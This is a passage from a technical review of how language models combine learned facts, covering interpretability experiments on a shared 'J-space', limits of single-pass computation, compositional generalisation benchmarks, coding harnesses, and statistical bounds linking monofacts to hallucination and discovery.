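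On comparison tasks, by contrast, the models succeeded even with people who had never featured in a comparison during training. To say which of two people is older, a model can look up both ages at the same time in its early layers and compare them afterwards. Whether a model can use a fact in a new combination may therefore depend on whether the task needs its facts in sequence or in parallel.

The tests on Claude do not show whether larger models have overcome the problem with sequences. The tests used ordinary facts about animals and countries, and these facts probably appeared together in many ways in the training text. Wang and colleagues controlled exactly which facts appeared together, but their models were small and their facts were artificial.

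### Making one result available to many operations

A model often needs the same piece of information for different purposes. Nanda explains that when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it recalls many things about him at once, including basketball and Chicago, before it has processed the text that determines which are relevant. If the concept is stored in a consistent form, later layers don't need a separate version for each purpose.

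Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one such form serves several operations. They used prompts that asked for a country's capital, language or continent, and replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time. The model's answers changed to the Chinese capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement made the matching answer the most probable 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Countries gave the best results and number words the worst. The paper does not establish whether models process small numbers differently or the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

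Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states made up of a few of these directions the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. To test whether later computations depend on this part of the residual stream, they split the internal pattern for each intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance, but exchanging it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the outside part redirected it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values.

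Models can use the same information for some tasks without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model can therefore use knowledge reliably in a practised task without relying on the form that other operations need.

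A broader test on Sonnet 4.5 gave a similar result. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Anthropic reports that fluent speech, correct grammar and recall of simple facts also survived.

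These results come from interventions on large commercial models, so they are causal evidence at a much larger scale than the experiments on copying. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests on Claude because its weights are not public. Nanda's replication makes it less likely that the main findings apply only to Claude, although he doubts some of the more detailed claims about the structure of the J-space. The lens detects which concepts are active but not how they relate to one another. It might find "dog", "man" and "bite" without showing whether the dog or the man did the biting, and many new ideas depend on that kind of difference.

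### How many steps fit into one pass

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and followed the intermediate values through its layers. The direction representing 21 became the most active first, followed by those for 42 and the answer, 49. Interventions confirmed that the model used these values at the depths where they appeared.

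The J-space also seems to hold few unrelated ideas at once. About 25 directions are typically active at a position, but many belong to the same topic. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were active at any one position across all layers combined, and a single layer held one or two. Attention can still retrieve earlier words from their own positions, but a silent calculation that needs many unrelated intermediate results at once may exceed what one position can hold.

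Written reasoning relaxes both limits. Once a model has written an intermediate result, it can build on that result with a full pass through all its layers when it produces the next token. In the removal test on Sonnet 4.5, accuracy on GSM8K fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model storing in its written text what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. A model can therefore spread a long derivation over many passes, as long as each written step fits into one.

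## Where composition breaks down

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can reliably combine what they know. Networks mostly failed early tests, and they still fail some recent ones. But several scores that looked like firm limits rose sharply once models could write out intermediate steps or run code.

### The systematicity argument and its tests

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a famous argument against neural networks as models of the mind. They started from the observation that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity, and argued roughly as follows:

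1. Human thought is systematic. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts.
2. This is what we should expect if thoughts have parts and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. In a neural network without such structure, one of these abilities could exist without the other.
4. Therefore, neural networks do not explain systematicity, unless they merely implement a system of structured symbols.

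Under the third premise, a network might still happen to be systematic. The argument is about what the architecture guarantees, but the practical question for a language model is what training produces. If thousands of names occur both before and after "loves", a rule that works for any name lowers the training loss on all of them, so training puts some pressure on the network to learn it.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested composition in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In the best-known split, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, but it contains the other verbs in many commands, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The test set includes commands such as "jump twice". The recurrent networks of the time did almost perfectly when the split was random and failed almost completely on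 this one. COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, applied the same idea to translating English sentences into formal representations of their meaning. A noun might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Networks again did much worse on the new combinations than on familiar ones.

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a comparison of pretrained models on compositional generalisation tasks. Fine-tuning larger models generally brought no improvement or made the results worse. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

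In 2023, Lake and Baroni responded to their own earlier result by training a standard transformer on many small puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules. In each puzzle, the network had to interpret new instructions after seeing a few examples. After this training, it combined unfamiliar words about as systematically as human volunteers did. Since the architecture was standard, the improvement came from the training. The network still failed when the correct output was longer than any it had trained on.

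Such tests are hard to apply to large language models. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, identify the main problem as combination leakage, which means that the model may have seen a combination in pretraining even if researchers keep it out of the examples they supply. They also object that a correct answer does not show whether the model found the underlying rule.

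An alternative test is to show a model all the examples and ask for a program that reproduces them. Each example pairs a string of four letters with a 4 × 4 grid. Every letter has two possible values and controls four squares. A program that captures this structure needs only eight entries, one for each value of each letter, instead of a list of all 16 strings with their grids. When each letter controlled one row, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 out of 100 for finding the structure. When each letter controlled four random squares, its programs still got almost every grid right, but it scored less than 1 because it had mostly listed the examples. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but o3-mini's programs for the random squares are a clear case of correct outputs from what was essentially a lookup table.

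### Multiplication and compounding errors

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues proposed an influential explanation for why language models fail on multi-step problems. They represented a calculation as a graph in which each node is an intermediate result, with arrows to the results that depend on it. To multiply 37 by 48, for instance, one computes 7 × 8 = 56, writes 6 and carries 5, then computes 3 × 8 + 5 = 29, which gives a first row of 296. The second row is 1,480, and the sum is 1,776. The graph grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

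Dziri and colleagues found that the models of 2023 could multiply small numbers but failed on larger ones, even after fine-tuning on many small problems. When a model answered correctly, parts of the calculation's graph were more likely to have appeared in its training data than when it answered wrongly. They concluded that the models were matching memorised pieces of calculations and had not learned the general procedure. The evidence for matching is a correlation, but the failure on larger numbers supports the same conclusion.

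Their other explanation was that errors compound. If a task has n steps, each correct with probability p independently of the rest, and any mistake spoils the answer, then

P(correct answer) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, its chance of success is about 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.00004 for 1,000. Under these assumptions, even a model that rarely makes mistakes will almost always fail at a long enough task.

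The formula can be too pessimistic because it assumes that a mistake is permanent. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten before continuing, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is about 90%. The formula can also be too pessimistic when mistakes cluster in difficult problems. If 90% of problems never cause a mistake, and each step in the other 10% fails a tenth of the time, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but the model solves at least 90% of the problems. However, the formula can be too optimistic, because steps may become less reliable as a chain gets longer.

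### What one pass cannot compute

Some failures follow from the architecture, however well a model is trained. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2024 that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions if their domains are large enough.

Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the employer of each of n people, then asks who employs Alan's mother. The layer has to identify the mother before it can know which employer matters. But all the attention heads in a layer choose where to attend at the same time, using vectors that do not yet encode the answer to the first lookup. To be sure of success, they would have to pass on enough information to reconstruct the whole table of employers. Each head passes on a fixed number of values at limited precision, so this becomes impossible when

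n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of heads, d the number of values per head and p the number of bits per value. For a layer with 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, the right-hand side is about 66,000 bits, so the layer must get some questions wrong once there are more than about 5,300 people.

A second layer removes this obstacle, just as it allowed the small transformers of Song and colleagues to copy sequences. But a model with any fixed number of layers faces a similar problem when the chain of dependent steps is long enough. Peng and colleagues showed that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve some of these tasks on large inputs if certain widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true.

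Written reasoning relaxes this limit, since the model could write the name of Alan's mother first and then look up her employer. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier proofs that written steps increase a transformer's effective depth, and that even very simple next-token predictors can approximate any computable function if they train on written steps. These proofs establish what a model could compute with suitable weights and enough steps, but they don't guarantee that training will find those weights.

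### Longer chains and unseen combinations

Liang and colleagues also tested written reasoning directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to transform strings of six symbols with five operations: reversing the string, rotating it, substituting symbols, duplicating and removing duplicates. Some versions learned to write out each intermediate string, while others learned to give only the final answer. The table shows their accuracy on chains of three to nine operations, averaged over three training runs:

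| Length of training chains | Written steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| One | No | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Three | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Three and five | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three and five | No | 51% | 27% | 12% | 6% |

A model trained on three-step chains could solve most nine-step chains, but only if it wrote out the steps. A few five-step examples helped further, although each used at most two different operations.

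Accuracy nevertheless fell faster than the compounding formula predicts. The model trained on single steps solved 92% of three-step chains, which implies an accuracy of about 97% per step if errors are independent. At that rate it should have solved 77% of nine-step chains, but it solved 22%. The model trained on three-step chains should have solved 98% of the nine-step chains, but it solved 79%. Individual steps seem to become harder in a long chain. At each step the model copies out the list of remaining operations, and in a nine-step chain this list starts three times as long as any in the three-step training data. Repeated duplication can also make the strings longer.

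The same issue limits the theory in the paper. Liang and colleagues prove that, for a model that always picks the most probable token,

R ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here R is the expected loss on the final answer, Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i when the earlier steps are correct, T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens per step and B is the largest possible loss. The model can choose a wrong token only if it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least log 2. Averaged over the tokens of a step, this is at least (log 2)/k. A step that often goes wrong therefore has a high expected loss. Every wrong chain has a first wrong step, so adding the losses over the steps gives the bound.

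The bound means that a model can succeed on a long task without having seen one, as long as it is good enough at every step. This standard is demanding, because for nine steps of 20 tokens, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the average loss per token is below about 0.004. The formula also uses the losses on the steps of the long task, which may differ from the steps in training. Liang and colleagues add a term to the bound to account for this mismatch.

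The test of unseen combinations removed one operation from all the multi-step training examples and kept it only in single-step ones, as SCAN does with "jump". Models that wrote out their steps solved between 67% (when the held-out operation was duplication) and 87% (reversal) of nine-step chains. Without written steps, the figures for these two operations were 3% and 6%. If the test chains used operations at random, 87% of the nine-step chains would have contained the held-out one, so the models could not have scored this well by solving only the chains without it. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data may have included such combinations, but that would not explain why the same model did so badly without written steps.

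Accuracy also depended on what the model wrote at each step. When Liang and colleagues removed the full record of the current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%, while accuracy on three-step chains hardly changed. The size of the drop is uncertain because results for some operations varied widely between training runs.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

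A model can also fail because it has learned to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the relevant information. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* using sentence patterns, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned open OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own pattern.

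The models answered well when a question used the pattern that training had paired with that kind of fact, but much worse when it used a pattern from another subject. Accuracy fell from 94% to 40% for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, and from 92% to 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Replacing key words with their antonyms hardly affected accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same.

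This experiment probably exaggerates the problem. To avoid giving clues about the subject, Shaib and colleagues used vague sentences, such as one that says a place has "a fundamental association" with a country. The sentence pattern was therefore one of the few signs of which fact a question was about, so it was reasonable for a model to use it. A question about a place has no obvious right answer when it is written in the pattern used for genres.

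Their tests of models without this special training are more relevant, although the results are mixed. On a task that asks whether short messages are positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 48% when they reworded the prompt with synonyms so that it followed a pattern from another task. On a logical inference task, OLMo's accuracy fell from 61% to 46%, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%.

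The best-known example from this research is the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which a model answered with "France". The model could have produced this answer from the strong association between Paris and France, without relying on grammar. Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that the team also wants to examine reasoning models, so its existing results do not show how often models still make this mistake when they reason at length before answering.

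### When larger networks do learn to combine

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which each sentence pattern always occurred with the same kind of fact, so nothing in that data taught the models to separate the two. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) examines more generally what training data a network needs before it can handle new combinations.

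They built families of tasks from M modules, with each task using up to K of them. A module is a matrix of numbers, Θ, and a task is a function that adds up the chosen matrices with different strengths:

f(x) = Ω ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) x)

The strengths z specify the task, and at most K of them are nonzero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules, and the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues trained a simple feedforward network on some of the tasks to predict f(x) from a description of the task and an input x, then tested it on the rest.

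The networks did better on held-out tasks as the family of tasks grew, even when the researchers held out the same large fraction of the family. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better, although they could have used their extra capacity to memorise the training tasks. The form of the task description, whether a list of module strengths, an instruction in words or a set of examples, made little difference. With 16 modules, the networks' outputs explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks for all six kinds of description.

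A proof by Redhardt and colleagues helps to explain this. A network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, whereas memorising every task would require exponentially many. The general solution is therefore much smaller than the memorised one once there are enough tasks. Redhardt and colleagues do not prove that training always finds the general solution.

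Success also depended on what the training tasks covered. A network can't learn a module that never appears. It also failed when one group of modules never appeared together with another, because several different families of tasks then fit the training data equally well. Performance fell noticeably if some modules were rare, but not if a few were unusually common. Similarly, the small transformers of Wang, Yue and colleagues could not use a fact as the second step of a deduction if they had only learned it individually.

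Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that more data helped image models generalise to new combinations of concepts only if it contained a greater variety of concepts and combinations. The pretrained models they tested did better than chance on new combinations, but far from perfectly.

These results weaken the case that a network needs a built-in system of symbols to be systematic, but they come from artificial tasks and image models. Nobody knows exactly which combinations the training text of a large language model covers. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that larger models often still do worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. If their findings carry over to language, a model is most likely to miss a rare result that depends on a fact or technique that appears in very few contexts in the training text, and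 the novelty of the combination would matter less.

### Known algorithms in rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* tests whether models can express familiar algorithms in programming languages they have rarely seen. It has 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, and asks for solutions in five esoteric languages. Brainfuck programs use only eight different symbols, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents one unit at a time. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public GitHub repositories as each of these languages.

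The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, with documentation in the prompt, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, March 2026) achieved in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter. No model solved a problem above the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, and allowing eight attempts instead of one helped little.

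In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most of GPT-5.4's programs broke the language's rules and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, its programs were usually valid but often carried out the wrong steps. The model seemed to start from the right algorithm but make mistakes in translating it, such as moving one memory cell too far.

The gap between 100% and 11% reflects the difficulty of these languages as well as their unfamiliarity, because their designers made them awkward on purpose. Even a person who knew Brainfuck well would take much longer to write a program that sorts a list in it than in Python. A language as convenient as Python but with an invented syntax would better isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

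A later experiment also produced higher top scores. The EsoLang-Bench website originally listed 13.8% on Brainfuck as the best result for a system that could run its own code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six models a workspace where they could edit files, test programs as often as they liked and reuse earlier work. The models had three chances to submit each solution. The experiment left out one of the five languages, Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow. Over the other four, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%.

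The two best models often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing the code directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character program, which passed. In Python, it could name memory cells and reuse code instead of keeping track of every position itself.

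Sharma and colleagues checked how much this mattered by forbidding it:

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | Generators allowed | Generators forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 29 |

Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved far more problems than the five it had solved in the original study, so being able to test and revise its work probably also helped a lot. This supports the reply to the compounding formula, because a model that can find its mistakes does not have to get every step right the first time. But models differed in how much they benefited from feedback. Opus solved more problems when it could run more tests, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none in Brainfuck or Befunge-98, however many tests it ran.

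Knowing the strategy was not enough for the weaker models either. Given a written description of it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. When Sonnet also received a library of Python tools for building generators, which contained no solutions to the test problems, it solved 64. Haiku went from four to seven. Sonnet could combine the tools once it had them, but had not managed to build them itself.

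With tools available, GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly, which leaves newer models almost no room to improve. The score also changes what the original result means, because the model could not reliably write these programs directly from the documentation but could produce them by combining a language it knew well with rules it could look up and test.

### Harnesses that break up long tasks

Coding tools of this kind are examples of a harness, the software that supplies a language model's inputs and carries out its actions. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, propose that a good harness can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones, so that each call to the model has an input of a kind it can handle. They call this "locally in-distribution".

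The Recursive Language Model is a harness that stores a long document outside the model's context. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. For example, it can count the questions about people in a long list by having copies label a few questions at a time and adding up the results in code. The same program works for a list eight times as long.

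Zhang and colleagues used rewards to train Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, the model improved on the long versions as it improved on the short ones. Without it, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. Some of the longest inputs had several million tokens, far more than the model's context window normally holds, so the comparison partly reflects that limit. What the model had learned also carried over to new subjects when the same way of dividing up the task still worked. For instance, after training on classifying questions, it did better at detecting spam.

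In this arrangement, an ordinary program holds the variables and repeats the steps, as it did in the Brainfuck experiments. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that a network could do this alone, and they could reply that explicit symbols are doing it here. But the network writes the program, so the combined system can still reach results the network would be unlikely to produce directly.

The benefits were much smaller when the new tasks did not share a structure with the training tasks. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised Qwen3-30B's average score in the harness from 15.3 to 22.3. That was no better than the 22.6 it scored without the training or the harness. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 46.1 to 48.5 on average but got worse on some benchmarks.

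Zhang and colleagues got better results with a more targeted method. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to study examples from each benchmark and create artificial tasks that required the same strategy. Training Qwen3.8-27B on solutions to these tasks raised its average to 58.5. The new model had not been trained on the test questions, but its training relied on another model to work out how to divide up each type of problem.

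Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the trained model could combine whole tasks. They selected 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and arranged them in random sequences of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks were independent, the model should have completed about 90% of the sequences, even without the second attempt it was allowed at each task. It completed 55.2%. Because the tasks were chosen for the model's earlier success, its true success rate on them was probably a little lower, which may explain some of the shortfall. But when the researchers trained it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after solving each one, it completed 77.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having the earlier tasks in its context. Advising the model to use fresh copies, without training it to do so, reduced its success to 47.2%.

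## How much probability models give to truths they have not seen

A model that can combine what it has learned still has to choose among an enormous number of new statements. Most of them are false, and the typical set does not separate the true ones from the false ones. Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has left out, and researchers have used such estimates to calculate how often a language model should state things it has never read and how often those statements should be true.

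### Estimating what a sample has left out

Suppose ten documents each state one fact. Four state fact A, three state fact B, and facts C, D and E appear once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next document states a true fact that none of the ten contained. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of documents whose fact occurs exactly once, which here is 30%. Such a fact is called a monofact, and this share is the monofact rate.

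To see why the estimate works, remove one of the ten documents at random and treat it as new. The other nine lack its fact only if that fact is a monofact, which happens three times in ten. More generally, if a fact has probability p in each document, the chance that it occurs exactly once in n documents is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by n gives the expected monofact rate:

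Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 documents, because a fact with probability p is absent from all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and when absent it adds p to the missing mass. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many facts exist or how common they are. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so it is crude for ten documents but accurate for millions.

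### Why a calibrated model must state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the missing mass to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can infer from other facts. They assume that:

- each document contains at most one such statement;
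- the training data contain only true ones;
- false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least eˢ;
- given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text. They call this regularity.

The result also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala group all the statements that a language model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, this probability equals the statements' average frequency in real text. Miscalibration, written Mis below, is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the one that gives each statement its group's average frequency.

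If μ is the monofact rate and n the number of training documents, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ μ − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

For example, take a million documents, a monofact rate of 0.2, miscalibration of 0.05, s = 20 and δ = 0.01. The last two terms come to less than 0.007, so at least 14% of the model's statements of this kind are false.

In the proof, a calibrated model produces unseen statements about as often as they appear in new text, so the total probability it gives them is close to the missing mass. Under the assumptions, nearly all unseen statements are false, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid these falsehoods, but it would give no probability to statements that make up a fifth of new text. Its miscalibration would then be about 0.2, which cancels the monofact rate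 in the bound.

Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. The model is useless in practice because it picks at random from seen and unseen statements in the right proportions.

The bound depends heavily on the regularity assumption. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in expected frequency, the third term in the bound is n times larger. In the example it rises from less than a millionth to about 0.62, and the bound no longer guarantees any hallucinations. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this version guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough. They also distinguish the claim that some hallucination is unavoidable from the claim that its rate is close to the missing mass.

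The bound does not cover every kind of error. Most published articles appear in many reference lists and indexes, so few of them should be monofacts, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent citations. They suggest the model's limited capacity may be the cause. The bound also does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item from the previous one. They trained them on lists of facts about films and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay below the monofact rate.

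They also fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training increased miscalibration and reduced hallucinations by about 40%. Late repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, although early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. The best timing therefore seems to depend on the architecture, and deliberate miscalibration is not a reliable way to reduce hallucinations.

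### Making room for discoveries

A discovery, in this setting, is a true statement that the training data did not contain. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions almost rule discoveries out. The expected probability that a model gives to unseen truths is

Σ g(y) × P(y is true | training data)

where the sum runs over unseen statements and g(y) is the probability that the model produces y. Such a sum can't exceed the largest chance of truth among the unseen statements. Regularity makes all these chances equal, and the scarcity of truths makes them at most about e⁻ˢ. With s = 20, a model would make no more than about two discoveries per billion statements, however it was trained. This follows from assuming that the data contain no clues about which unseen statements are true.

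In science, known facts offer clues about unseen ones. Known compounds, for example, suggest which others might exist. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides unseen statements into two groups. The first, called the frontier, contains statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Each has a probability of being true between α and β, where 0 < α ≤ β < 1. The second contains all other unseen statements, which are arbitrary and almost all false.

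This gives an exchange rate between discoveries and falsehoods. Let γ be the average chance of truth on the frontier, weighted by how often the model produces each candidate. As an average of numbers between α and β, it must also lie between them, so

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected frontier falsehoods = γ/(1 − γ) ≤ β/(1 − β)

A model that explores safer candidates gets a better rate, but its discoveries are likely to be more incremental.

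The upper bound on discovery is

probability of a discovery ≤ β × (μ + Mis + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

To prove it, Uzunoglu and colleagues note that at most a fraction β of the frontier's probability can fall on truths. The frontier's total probability is at most the missing mass plus the miscalibration, and the monofact rate estimates the missing mass.

For a lower bound, they also need ρ, the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier:

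probability of a discovery ≥ α(1 − ρ) × (μ − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n))

Here the bracketed term is a lower bound on the total probability the model gives to unseen statements, and it comes from Kalai and Vempala's proof. A share 1 − ρ of that probability falls on the frontier, and at least a fraction α of that share falls on true statements.

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, α is 0.05, β is 0.1 and half of the unseen probability falls outside the frontier. Ignoring the error terms, the probability of a discovery is at least 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005 and at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The model produces between 9 and 19 frontier falsehoods for each discovery. If its unseen statements have a total probability of exactly 0.2, 0.1 falls inside the frontier and the upper limit drops to 0.01. Including falsehoods outside the frontier, the model produces between 19 and 39 falsehoods per discovery.

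Both bounds require that no calibration group contain both a frontier candidate and a statement from the training data. Otherwise, averaging within the group could transfer probability from known facts to candidates. This condition is demanding because a model might well give a fact that appears once in its training data the same probability as a good guess. Miao and Kearns describe monofacts and plausible falsehoods as statistically indistinguishable in the uncertain part of a model's distribution. The exchange rate does not need this condition, but it follows almost directly from the definition of the frontier. Its practical value depends on estimating α and β, which Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

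### Truths that follow from known ones

One objection is that many discoveries are deducible. A model can correctly state that 17 is less than 124,398 even if nobody has written it down, regardless of how many facts occur only once in the training data. If discoveries can be deduced in this way, the monofact rate should not limit them.

Uzunoglu and colleagues reply that discoveries do not fit neatly into either category, because scientists often reach them by abduction, guessing at a plausible hypothesis before they can establish it. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a statement obvious if the training data already determine it, and they treat obvious statements as part of what is known.

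The reply is reasonable for a new material, since the known compounds may suggest that it is stable without proving it. It works less well for mathematics, where a theorem can follow from familiar axioms but not be "obvious", and can take centuries to prove. The formal model also excludes such theorems because, although they are absent from the training data, their probability of being true given the axioms is 1, which is above any permitted β. A model's difficulty with a hard proof is finding the steps, and counting facts does not measure how difficult that search is.

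The bounds use the chance that a claim is true given the data, and ignore the work needed to calculate that chance. They therefore apply most naturally to empirical questions that the training data leave open. They apply less naturally to a mathematical conjecture, even though it might still look like a frontier candidate to a mathematician with limited time.

### Experiments on materials and DNA

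Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries by fine-tuning two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, each prompt gave a material's elements, some target properties and its crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. The model had to propose the exact formula. The fine-tuning examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot. Both models' pretraining data ended before either date.

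The researchers built training sets with the same number of examples and monofact rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They counted a chemical system, meaning a combination of elements, as a monofact if it occurred in only one example. In the theory, a monofact is a statement rather than a chemical system. Water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same chemical system, so a training set with one example of each would contain no monofacts by the researchers' count, although each compound occurs once. The models trained first on 10,000 examples without reasoning, then on 4,000 with reasoning that Claude Opus 5 had written to support the known answers.

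In the genomics task, the model had to find a single edit to a sequence of 200 DNA bases that would produce specified changes in gene-regulating activity in three cell types. A training sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other. For this task, the researchers held out test examples at random instead of by date.

In both tasks, a discovery meant recovering the recorded answer exactly. Discoveries increased with the monofact rate for both models, after both stages of training, and with either one attempt or 16. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of test materials that the model recovered at least once in 16 attempts was:

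| Monofact rate in training | Structure in the prompt | No structure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The crystal structure describes the material that the model is supposed to find, so providing it gives the model information that a real discoverer might lack. But this does not explain the effect of monofacts, because the gain from 0% to 100% was 6.5 percentage points with the structure and 6.7 without it, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.8. Letting the model reason for longer raised the scores, but the trend remained.

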